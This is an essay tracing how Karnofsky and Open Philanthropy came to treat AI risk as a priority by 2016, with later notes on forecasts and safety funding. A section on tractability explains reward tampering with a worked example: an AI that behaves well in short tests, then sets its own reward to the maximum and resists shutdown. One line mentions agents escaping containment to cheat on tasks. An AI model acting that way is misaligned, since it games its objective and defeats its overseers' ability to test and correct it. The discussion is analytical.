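In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that an important topic usually has a community with deep expertise and the credentials to show it. SI's staff did not look like that community, so he inferred that the real experts were elsewhere.

He also thought he could guess the experts' unstated argument. His friends in technical fields often found the distinction between tools and agents intuitive, and no SI supporter had given him a good reason to expect agents. So his best guess was that the experts' argument had something to do with tools, though this was his own argument and he had not heard them make it.

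The experts' silence alone couldn't show whether Karnofsky was right. An outsider would hear nothing whether experts had a good rebuttal they hadn't bothered to publish or had never thought about the subject. To tell these cases apart, he had to ask the experts or wait for something to provoke them into answering, and over the next three years he did both.

### Asking people who worked on AI

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI professionally. They gave him the impression that their colleagues mostly had no interest in MIRI's topics or avoided them for fear of seeming unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the risks. He had already consulted some technical people before the move. Amodei had joined his 2011 call with Tallinn, and GiveWell (2012) lists a conversation that December with eight people, including Amodei, Steinhardt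 and Christiano.

GiveWell Labs began investigating AI risk in January 2014. Alexander Berger, a GiveWell researcher, interviewed three senior computer scientists that winter and spring, two of them together with Steinhardt.

Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to giving the rebuttal Karnofsky expected. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he thought advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He argued that criminals have a clear incentive to write computer viruses, but that few researchers have any incentive to build an AI that threatens society. This is a reasonable point about deliberate harm, but it doesn't cover accidents, which Mitchell could imagine only in the very long run. He also said that there was little focused discussion of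 the subject and that researchers should give it at least some thought.

Nine days later Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the leading AI textbook, said the risks needed attention now. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he explained why his colleagues paid them so little:

- They associated the idea with science fiction and with people who lacked technical credentials.
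- Some took it as an attack on their field.
- They were busy with problems that would matter sooner.
- They had no technical framework for studying the question rigorously.

None of these is a reason to think the risk is small, and Russell knew the field as well as anyone.

Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University was more doubtful. He saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves in a runaway chain reaction. CALO, a military-funded digital assistant he had worked on, could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. But in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he suggested that AI researchers might not be especially good judges of AI safety. He pointed out that the engineers who developed jet propulsion weren't necessarily the right people to predict whether anyone would use it to build bombers.

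Three interviews are a small sample. Two of the three professors gave brief reasons for doubt, but none described a body of work in which experts had examined the danger and rejected it.

By June 2014 Karnofsky was leaning towards his later view. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) ranked AI below biosecurity and geoengineering, and was inclined to defer to the majority of experts. Karnofsky added a note saying he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He guessed that experts were not acting "despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now".

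He quoted this guess in his 2016 account but left out an earlier sentence of the note, where he said the stakes were large enough to justify work "even at a relatively low probability of having impact". That reasoning comes closer than usual to Pascal's mugging, though a relatively low probability isn't necessarily tiny.

### The reception of *Superintelligence*

A few weeks later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that AI might go quickly from human level to far beyond it, and that a very powerful machine with a badly chosen goal could wipe out humanity without malice. In one of his examples, an AI that manages a factory is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth into paperclips.

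Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it came out. He thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying without much success, though Bostrom stated it more clearly and carefully. He expected people in AI to ignore the book or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and friends in the field told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues. He read the book's critics and was not convinced. He noticed that no AI researcher was using anything like his tool argument, which made him doubt that the argument had ever explained why they were silent about AI risk.

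The book worked as a test because it gave experts a reason to speak. Suppose, for illustration, that Karnofsky began 80% sure that they had strong hidden rebuttals. If they did, so prominent a book should have drawn one out, so put the chance of seeing no good rebuttal at 0.2. If they didn't, put it at 0.8, since somebody might still have thought of one. The two ways of ending up without a good rebuttal then have these probabilities:

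- hidden rebuttals exist, but nobody produces one: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- no hidden rebuttals exist, and nobody produces one: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

They are equally likely, so this one observation should lower his confidence in hidden rebuttals from 80% to 50%.

The result depends on how likely an expert with a good rebuttal was to publish it. If many such experts thought the book too silly to answer, the chance that one would stay silent might be 0.5 instead of 0.2, and Karnofsky should have remained about 71% sure. The result also depends on who decides what counts as a good rebuttal. Karnofsky had felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas for years, but he was now relying partly on his own judgment that the critics were wrong.

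Open Philanthropy's 2015 report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes fairly extensive attempts by Karnofsky's staff to find sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risks. It calls *The Myth of AI*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, representative of what they found, and most of it unconvincing. The report agrees with Russell that many critics were answering the wrong argument. They discussed conscious machines with hostile emotions, while Bostrom was worried about a machine that faithfully pursued a badly specified goal.

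The earlier interviews complicate Karnofsky's account in two ways. First, he lists Russell's agreement as part of the reaction to the book, but Russell had told GiveWell much the same thing months before it appeared. Second, AI researchers were more familiar with Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents than he later suggested. Russell had drawn a very similar one between AI that makes decisions and a superintelligent "theorem-prover" that only evaluates whether propositions are valid. He said that people's willingness to act on the theorem-prover's output would limit most of its dangers. Dietterich, too, saw less benefit in giving machines autonomy over slow decisions. Neither used these points to dismiss AI risk, so Karnofsky could still conclude that such points didn't explain the experts' silence.

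### The Puerto Rico conference

Karnofsky's team had paused its investigation when it heard that the Future of Life Institute was planning a conference on AI safety, which took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy went with Steinhardt, and Karnofsky relied on their reports.

In an open letter that followed, prominent machine-learning researchers and many others recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then committed $10 million to such research, and about 300 teams applied, asking for nearly $100 million in total. This response suggests that many researchers had no strong objection to working on the subject, though grants attract applicants in any field.

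Open Philanthropy (2015) called the conference "a major update" in a post that March, so Karnofsky didn't invent its importance afterwards. He wrote in 2016 that it had "falsified" his earlier guess about hidden counterarguments, which is too strong. If the conference had been as good a test as the book, his confidence that good counterarguments existed would have fallen again, from 50% to 20%. But people who were worried about AI had organised it, and experts with the best counterarguments may not have attended. If the chance of hearing no good counterargument was 60% when such counterarguments existed and 80% when they didn't, his confidence should have fallen only to about 43%.

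Karnofsky accepted that the letter was too broad to count as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. His staff wrote in the 2015 report that if the signatories did mean to support research on losing control of AI, this was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they didn't, signing without a disclaimer suggested that they hadn't engaged with the question, which was also a reason for concern. This argument has some merit, since an expert with a strong rebuttal might have hesitated to sign. But the wording was so general that such an expert could easily have signed anyway.

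Open Philanthropy gathered better evidence in early 2016, when it asked for conversations with 35 AI researchers it didn't already know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics. Karnofsky described the 25 resulting conversations in his May 2016 essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. About three-quarters were with senior people. Most of them had not spent much time on the question, and there were fewer strong sceptics than expected. A few well-known researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk, and they were probably the people most likely to have a rebuttal.

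Karnofsky concluded that no academic field contained the relevant experts. The risks combined technical and social questions and did not belong to any particular branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom or some of MIRI's staff. In 2012 he had looked for experts who could tell him whether SI was right, and he now thought SI's own people had been among the closest there were to experts, even then.

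### Were agents easier to build after all?

The tool argument depended on two assumptions: that developers could make powerful AI transparent, and that tools were no harder to build than agents. Karnofsky had always accepted that either could be false, but thought both were probably true. He changed his mind as he learned more about deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and about reinforcement learning.

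DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, had trained a program to play Atari video games well by rewarding it for higher scores. Such a program learns by playing, so it is already an agent during training. Its developers could make it display a rating for every possible move, as Karnofsky's tool would, but they couldn't easily tell from the network why it rated one move above another. The program was very different from the six-line one Karnofsky had sent to Tallinn.

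He gave up the argument gradually. In the 2015 report, his staff still thought tools might arrive before agents and change the situation considerably. In 2016 he wrote that the tool approach had some potential but was more likely to prove infeasible than he had previously thought. A few years later, language models made tools look more promising for a while.

### Could early research still matter?

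During 2015 Karnofsky also came to expect transformative AI sooner. This weakened another of his old arguments, that technical safety work would be wasted because future AI would be so different from today's.

A rough example shows why the date matters so much. Suppose today's research has a 30% chance of still being relevant if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and a 1% chance if it takes longer. If arrival within 20 years is 1% likely, the research has about a 1.3% chance of being relevant. If it is 10% likely, Karnofsky's minimum estimate in 2016, that chance triples to 3.9%, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that AI arrives within 20 years.

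Karnofsky had also heard about specific problems that researchers could start on immediately, such as how to stop a reinforcement-learning system from tampering with its own reward signal. A system might behave well in every test and start tampering only after it had become quite sophisticated. He thought such problems were worth studying no matter how long transformative AI took to arrive.

In May 2016, Karnofsky wrote that he had long considered AI risk important and neglected, and that his biggest reservation had been whether anyone could do useful work on it. Four months later, he gave experts' silence as his main reason for holding back. These explanations are compatible, because he had taken the silence partly as a sign that no useful work was possible yet, a possibility he raised in his June 2014 note. But his claim that he had long considered the risk neglected isn't quite right,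 since in early 2015 he wondered whether Musk's money and the publicity had made the field too crowded.

### A better opinion of effective altruists

Karnofsky had always liked talking to the people who introduced him to SI, but he was wary of how much he liked it. He suspected that he and they both gave too much weight to a style of argument that was typically short and abstract and led to a startling conclusion, and that he ought to become more like people who had achieved something. When he tried such arguments on friends, they usually thought the arguments seemed "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

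By 2016 he regarded the effective altruism community as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group. He had compared causes by his own criteria and found that several of the community's favourites, including farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, did very well. He had also got to know its members better and was especially impressed by Carl Shulman, whom GiveWell had interviewed about catastrophic risks in September 2013 (Open Philanthropy, 2013). He decided that successful people outside the community were often too busy to think carefully about the subjects it focused on. MIRI had also improved, which raised his opinion of it as an organisation.

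Karnofsky's social circle may have contributed to this change. His housemate was Nick Beckstead, who had been at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with Bostrom, and Open Philanthropy announced in October 2014 that it was hiring Beckstead. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle was a relatively minor influence. He may be right, but people are poor judges of how much their friends affect them. In his May 2016 essay, he listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

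There is also a risk of counting the same evidence twice. Karnofsky thought better of the community because it had noticed AI risk early, and he took AI risk more seriously partly because he thought better of the community. He acknowledged in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that his changes of view had helped cause one another. That needn't be a mistake, since the book, the conference and the interviews were separate evidence. But because his new opinions agree, each looks better supported than it was.

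### Bentham, Bell Labs and feedback loops

When he started GiveWell, Karnofsky believed that one person's reasoning was extremely unreliable. He thought good ideas came from trying things, watching the results and adjusting, and that successful projects would spread because others copied them. AI safety work offered almost no chance to learn this way, but by 2016 that bothered him less.

Karnofsky still held much of his old view in January 2014, when he told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that plans for the far future had a bad record. In an edited email exchange from early that year (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, 2014), he admitted that he found it hard to convey his view of the far future's value. Most of the change therefore seems to have come quite late in this period.

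Karnofsky attributed his change of mind largely to reading history. One of GiveWell Labs' first projects reviewed 100 claimed successes in philanthropy. He found more impressive cases than he expected, and many had turned out much as their funders planned. So many came from a few large foundations that he doubted it was only luck. He also read about Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and DARPA (the American defence research agency), which had all produced great advances with little competition or accountability.

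Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, made a particular impression on Karnofsky. Bentham used fairly simple logic to reach conclusions that many people found repugnant. He called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and an end to the criminalisation of homosexual acts. Karnofsky had expected this way of thinking to produce many views that look misguided today, but he found no obvious examples in Bentham's case.

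This evidence is interesting but not very strong. Karnofsky did the reading mostly in his own time and kept no good records of it. People remember Bentham partly because he was right about so much, while most of those who reasoned just as simply and got things wrong are forgotten. Karnofsky's answer to this problem was that many scientists had made several unrelated contributions, which luck would rarely produce. But few people would call Bentham prescient for the years he spent promoting the panopticon, a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching them.

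Bell Labs is a weaker example for a different reason. Its scientists may have had little competition, but they could run experiments to see whether a device worked. Researchers working on the safety of future AI in 2016 could test ideas on existing systems, but not on the machines they were worried about.

Karnofsky no longer treated feedback loops as essential, but he still thought they were very valuable, that effective altruists gave them too little weight, and that donors with little time could sensibly prefer GiveWell's top charities. Dewey, his AI programme officer, said in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that it was really hard to get feedback on whether the work was helping, and proposed tracking the growth of the research field instead. Open Philanthropy can measure that growth, but a field can grow without making anyone safer.

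### The 2012 objections in 2016

Karnofsky had said in 2012 that more impressive endorsements could change his view of SI, and SI's main concern later gained some support. Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem, and senior researchers signed the open letter. Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates also spoke publicly about the dangers of AI, according to an Oregon State University article about Dietterich. Over the same period, Karnofsky came to give endorsements less weight and became less likely to treat their absence as evidence that an argument was invalid.

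It was reasonable to relax the test even as people began to pass it, because experts' silence shows very little if most of them haven't considered the question. An endorsement can still show that somebody has. To be consistent, Karnofsky also had to discount praise from people who had not studied the subject, and Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers.

Most of the new support was for AI risk as a cause, not for MIRI. Karnofsky had heard praise for Yudkowsky from a relevant expert as early as 2011. In the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, telling other developers that they really should listen to Yudkowsky. Karnofsky did not mention Looks in his 2012 essay.

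MIRI had dealt with some of the other complaints. By October 2013 its staff were running research workshops, and Yudkowsky's next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

In the table, an objection is "answered" if new evidence or a change at MIRI met it, "dropped" if Karnofsky gave it up, "bypassed" if his 2016 case no longer depended on it, and "kept" if he still held it.

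| Objection in 2012 | Status in 2016 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An AGI built on a theory of Friendliness would still cause a catastrophe. | Bypassed | Karnofsky wanted work on many technical problems, and his case did not require a proof of Friendliness. |
| SI neglected tool AI. | Mostly dropped | He saw no AI researcher use the argument against *Superintelligence*, and deep learning made transparent tools look harder to build. |
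| SI's theory matters only if AI jumps suddenly to general intelligence. | Bypassed | Transformative AI does not require a jump. Open Philanthropy still considered the speed of progress highly uncertain in 2015. |
| Later technology will make today's work irrelevant. | Dropped for AI safety in general | Karnofsky cited shorter timelines and problems that researchers could already study. His advisers still doubted that MIRI's theory would help. |
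| Successful AI may turn out friendly without special effort. | Dropped | Open Philanthropy thought machine learning had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring appropriate goals. |
| AGI may be too far off, and other threats may be closer. | Answered | Karnofsky now gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. |
| An AGI may not be powerful enough to take over, or may prefer to negotiate. | Kept as a doubt | Open Philanthropy wrote that superior intelligence with a bad goal would not necessarily dominate the world. |
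| SI argued its case badly. | Answered by Bostrom | Karnofsky found *Superintelligence* clearer and more careful than MIRI's own writing. |
| SI lacked impressive endorsements. | Partly answered, partly dropped | Russell and others supported the cause, and Karnofsky gave less weight to missing endorsements. |
| SI avoided tests and had achieved little. | Partly dropped, partly kept | He no longer thought feedback essential, but Open Philanthropy still had experts review MIRI's research. |
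| SI's staff overrated their own rationality. | Bypassed | He now valued how long people had thought about AI, and didn't need them to be unusually rational. |
| SI spent too little time on its main goal. | Answered | MIRI turned to technical research, and Open Philanthropy published his view that its focus had improved. |
| The theft showed poor hiring or weak financial controls. | Answered | Muehlhauser tightened the controls, and Open Philanthropy did not list them as a concern in 2016. |
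| A tiny chance of success cannot justify a donation. | Kept | He still rejected the argument, but now believed that MIRI's key staff rarely relied on it. |
| A charity does not deserve money just for being alone in its field. | Kept | Open Philanthropy judged MIRI separately from the cause and decided against a larger grant. |
| SI's work would probably increase the danger if it had any effect, so donors should withhold money. | Dropped in practice | Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016, despite strong reservations about its research. |

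## On what argument did Open Philanthropy make AI risk a priority in 2016?

Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. In an essay it published in May 2016, Karnofsky rated AI risk extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability. He argued that a much more powerful kind of AI might arrive within 20 years, that it could cause a catastrophe, and that hardly anyone was preparing for it. He did not argue that a catastrophe was likely. He expected AI to do more good than harm, and thought that the systems of 2016 posed few risks.

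### What would count as transformative AI?

The more powerful kind of AI he had in mind was transformative AI, which brings a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. That leaves a lot to individual judgment, so Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, added a more detailed definition. AI would count as transformative if it could do any of the following:

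- carry out all the work of human scientists, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a change
- perform, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages
- drive the change directly, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon

An AI could meet this definition without being conscious or matching people at everything. A program that excelled only at biology might transform the world without being an AGI. Karnofsky therefore had to assume much less about future technology than SI did.

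### At least 10% within 20 years

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more "with moderate robustness", and at 1% or more "with high robustness". By this he meant that he was fairly confident the most thorough investigation possible would arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident it would arrive at 1% or more. If he had thought the chance negligible, he would still have wanted Open Philanthropy to work on AI, but as a lower priority.

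Some of his evidence came from Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI and now worked for GiveWell as a research analyst. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) found only one survey of AI scientists who were chosen by a reasonably objective standard. For that survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited living AI scientists when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

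| Chance that such a machine exists | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

Both answers for a 10% chance fell within Karnofsky's 20 years, but he gave the survey little weight. He suspected most of the scientists had answered off the cuff. The dates could be too early if enthusiasts were more willing to respond, or too late if some respondents ignored how fast the field was growing. Muehlhauser's own 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years, and he warned that he might give a different one if asked again.

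Another common method is to estimate how much computation a human brain does and work out when a computer that powerful will be affordable. Muehlhauser gave this little weight too, because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude and most AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the bottleneck. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for years, yet nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could look after itself outdoors.

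Karnofsky relied mainly on long discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, who were his friends and early in their careers. They discussed whether AI would need many specialised ideas, such as one for reading scientific papers and another for designing experiments, or whether a few general methods would be enough for most tasks.

Deep learning had made the second possibility more believable. In the best-known image-recognition contest, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1%. Deep learning programs had also become much better at transcribing speech and had learned to play many Atari games. In March 2016, one beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five.

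The three advisers and three other young researchers then listed the kinds of reasoning that computers still couldn't do. The list wasn't obviously long, and none of the problems clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the researchers' estimates pointed to a probability of 10% or more. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, for which he could name several difficult steps that would take time. He gave such meat at most a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

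Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. Karnofsky didn't publish the list, the six researchers weren't a representative group, and he admitted that he couldn't expect to convince readers who hadn't heard the discussions. He also wrote that he knew of no solid justification for a probability below 10%. But he had just said that nobody had a solid basis for any estimate, so this is hardly an argument for choosing 10% over 5%. His case didn't depend on the difference, since a 5% chance of another industrial revolution would still deserve attention.

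### Earlier false alarms

AI researchers had made bold forecasts before. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. Muehlhauser concluded in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that such optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerated it. In 1970, for example, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky said the reporter had made the quotation up.

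The 67 computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were also less excited about AI than the legend suggests. Only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

Karnofsky concluded that there had been at least one false alarm, and admitted there was a substantial chance he would have believed it. He still didn't think this was a good reason to dismiss the forecasts of 2016. That seems right, because researchers became much more cautious after 1973, and one period of overconfidence is a small sample.

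### Misuse and accidents

Karnofsky worried that a government or a terrorist group could misuse AI to gain enormous power. He thought the possible damage was nearly limitless and might be permanent. Open Philanthropy's 2015 report gives an example that Amodei had suggested, in which the balance of nuclear deterrence could break down if one country expected another to hand its military strategy to a very capable AI. Amodei thought this might be among the most serious and least studied dangers of AI.

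He also worried about accidents, in which an AI pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Programmers might specify the goal badly, or the AI might fail to detect that its circumstances had changed. People might not catch the problem in time, because harmful behaviour can look like clever behaviour. Companies racing to release their systems might also skip precautions.

His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, because he expected people to take measures against it. But he had heard very different opinions and thought he might change his mind within a year. He gave less attention to unemployment and inequality, which he expected to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more help from others.

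Karnofsky argued that even with a "10% chance that this is relevant" discount, the stakes were higher than in any area of American policy that Open Philanthropy had explored. The best policy changes it had considered might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For illustration, a change worth $300 billion a year with a 10% chance of passing would have an expected value of $30 billion a year. World output in 2016 was roughly $75 trillion. If transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving, and handling it well rather than badly would change world output by only 10%, the expected difference would be $750 billion a year. This comparison does not estimate how much of that difference a donor could make.

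### How few people were working on it?

The organisations that worked on these risks were tiny. MIRI had revenue of $1,237,557 in 2014, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million in 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's 2015 report. Several others had only just started. Most of them had ties to the effective altruism community, and few of their staff had substantial experience in mainstream AI research.

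Elon Musk was the only large private donor Karnofsky knew of, and he was now concentrating on OpenAI. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute planned to give out about $6 million of Musk's $10 million in its first round of grants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* explains that Open Philanthropy's staff worked closely with the institute and decided that there were more good proposals than the institute could fund. So they added $1,186,000, in a grant that Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates to August 2015.

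The round funded 37 projects. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals at the first stage. Ten advanced, and four received funding. About eight projects would not have been funded without Open Philanthropy's grant, though the institute might have funded some of them by shrinking other grants. After a year, six of the eight were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

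Howie Lempel, who handled the grant, thought the results were worth the money but was less sure they were worth his time. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) also reports a growing worry that some academics would relabel their existing work as AI safety without changing it. A count of applicants or projects can therefore make a field look less neglected than it is.

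### What could anyone do in 2016?

Karnofsky had become less doubtful about tractability because of technical problems such as how to design systems that learn what people value, that people can understand, and that cope with unfamiliar conditions. In June he added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and others.

He explained one problem, reward tampering, in detail. DeepMind's Atari player could raise its reward only by scoring more points. A more capable system that was not confined to a game might find that it could set its own reward sensor to report the maximum at all times, which would fully satisfy its formal goal. It would then have a reason to stop people from shutting it down or changing the sensor back.

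An example (not Karnofsky's) shows why testing might miss the problem. Suppose a system earns 60 points a minute from honest work. Tampering takes 10 minutes, during which the system earns nothing, but afterwards it earns 100 points a minute. In a 20-minute test, honest work earns 1,200 points and tampering earns 1,000, so the system behaves well. In an hour of real use, honest work earns 3,600 and tampering earns 5,000. A system that can plan an hour ahead will then tamper, even though its goal is the same as it was in the test.

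Researchers could try to design a system that pursues an outcome in the world rather than the signal used to measure it. Karnofsky thought this work might reduce the danger directly or lead to better methods later. It would also give people with technical backgrounds a reason to enter the field, and he considered steady support for a growing field one of the things philanthropy does best. Such support often takes a very long time to pay off, so he treated a 20-year horizon as urgent.

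Bengio's 2026 account of agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks describes a failure closely related to this example.

### What Open Philanthropy committed

Karnofsky committed more senior staff time to AI than to any other cause in 2016, but he did not promise a fixed sum. He planned a formal review after about a year. Open Philanthropy had more money than staff to spend it, and he saw few AI safety grants that it could make quickly. He would normally have preferred a cause with more such grants. In 2017 Dewey said that AI was still taking up a lot of senior staff time.

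Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers for conversations that spring and spoke to 25 of them, which made Karnofsky slightly more positive. Most of those who had views were broadly supportive, and only a couple were highly sceptical. But the conversations were often short, and because they were confidential, he couldn't tell readers who had said what. If two of the 25 were strong sceptics, they made up 8% of that group. If the ten who didn't take part were all strong sceptics too, the share among all 35 would be 34%. The true share was probably well below that, even though some likely sceptics were among those who declined.

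He ended with a list of reservations:

- His estimate of when transformative AI might arrive was highly debatable, and he could not share everything behind it.
- Close advisers and effective altruists might be reinforcing one another's views.
- Publicity could lead to exaggerated news stories and premature regulation.
- AI companies and researchers might do all the relevant work anyway.
- It might be futile to plan for a technology so distant and so poorly understood.
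- Catastrophic accidents might turn out to be fairly easy to prevent.

Karnofsky did not claim to have answered these. He called the decision a risk worth taking, in line with what Open Philanthropy called "hits-based giving", where a funder accepts many failed projects for the sake of a few very large successes.

### What was left of SI's argument?

Karnofsky kept SI's central worry, that a powerful AI might pursue goals its makers did not intend. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), written for SI, had argued that human values are complex and difficult to specify. Open Philanthropy's 2015 report also argued that humans probably came to dominate other species through their intelligence, and that more intelligent machines might dominate humans. As far as Open Philanthropy's staff knew, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been the first to make such arguments.

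Much of the rest had gone, as this comparison with SI's case as Karnofsky understood it in 2012 shows.

| Question | SI's case | Karnofsky's case in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong? | An AI has goals that conflict with what humans want. | The same, or people misuse AI. |
| How bad could it be? | Humanity dies out, or worse. | A global catastrophe, perhaps a permanent one. |
| How likely is that? | Almost certain, unless someone takes great care. | Probably not very likely, but likely enough to matter. |
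| What kind of AI? | One that far exceeds humans in every relevant way. | Any AI that transforms the world. |
| How suddenly does it arrive? | In a jump to general intelligence. | At any speed, though a fast change would be more dangerous. |
| What should people do? | Complete a theory of Friendliness before anyone builds an AGI. | Work on many technical and policy problems, often with existing methods. |
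| Who should do it? | A small team, which might build the first AGI itself. | A growing field in which leading AI researchers play a large part. |

The disagreement over the likelihood of a catastrophe has the largest practical consequences. One reply under Karnofsky's 2012 essay summed up SI's outlook as "Most math kills you, safe math is rare and hard". Someone who believes this will want AI development to stop until a theory is ready. Karnofsky expected most people to be careful when the time came, so he could support safety research while development went on.

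The 2016 case was easier to defend because it relied on fewer assumptions, but it was also vaguer about how to make a very powerful AI safe. Karnofsky had thought SI's one plan would fail. He offered a list of research topics instead and hoped that a larger field would find a plan. That was reasonable for a funder in 2016, when nobody knew what the technology would look like.

### The forecast after ten years

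Karnofsky's 20 years end in May 2036, so a little over half of them have passed. AI agents now carry out long programming and research tasks, which is most of the way from the Atari player to something like an automated scientist. They do not yet perform most of the jobs that existed in 2016, partly because many of those jobs involve physical work. Levermore (2023) compared AI progress with a 2016 survey of experts and found a similar pattern. By March 2023, text generation and coding had advanced faster than the experts predicted, while robotics and game playing had advanced more slowly.

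If transformative AI had been equally likely to arrive in each of the 20 years, and nobody had learned anything since 2016, the 10% chance given then would now be about 5% for the years that remain. Few people who follow the field would now go that low. In Cold Takes' *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today*, written about five years after the original forecast, Karnofsky still gave more than a 10% chance by 2036, and about 50% by 2060. In 2026, the person who leads AI safety and biosecurity grants at Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, wrote in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years.

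Experts still disagree widely about AI timelines. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses a 2023 survey about when machines will be able to do every human task or occupation. The median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Full automation is much harder to achieve than transformative AI, and the survey predates most of today's AI agents.

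Individual forecasters are often just as unsure. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting very fast progress, gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195.

Muehlhauser had wanted someone to repeat the expert survey every few years with a larger sample. Open Philanthropy later helped fund something similar, the panel of experts described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

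No outcome in 2036 can prove Karnofsky's forecast of "at least 10%" wrong. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn much from old long-range forecasts, partly because so many were too imprecise to check. Karnofsky's forecast was more precise than most, since he gave a date and described what would count as fulfilling it. Judging by the evidence available in 2026, it was a sensible lower limit, but anyone who read it as his best guess would probably have been too complacent.

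A later, harsher post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, accuses Open Philanthropy of having bad AI timelines and bad estimates of the chance that superintelligence would ruin humanity, and of letting these beliefs control funding. The charge about timing doesn't fit the 2016 forecast very well, because Karnofsky gave only a minimum probability and used it to argue for urgency. The charge about ruin is harder to settle. Karnofsky expected that when transformative AI was very close, many people would be intensely aware of the risks and work to reduce them. Many people are now aware of them, but Coefficient Giving's head of AI grants still thinks "the world isn't ready".

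### Is AI safety still neglected?

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, is about 130 times MIRI's revenue in 2014.

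Other donors now fund AI safety too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Longview Philanthropy will give about $350 million in 2026, the OpenAI Foundation $250 million and the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic $100 million. Its estimates for all listed funders total roughly $1.8 billion, though many are guesses and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

AI safety is no longer neglected by the standard of 2016, so Karnofsky's argument that almost nobody else was paying for this work no longer holds. A new donor now needs to ask what the existing funders are missing. But more than half of the total funding comes from Coefficient Giving, which leaves the field heavily dependent on one organisation. The total is also small compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable.

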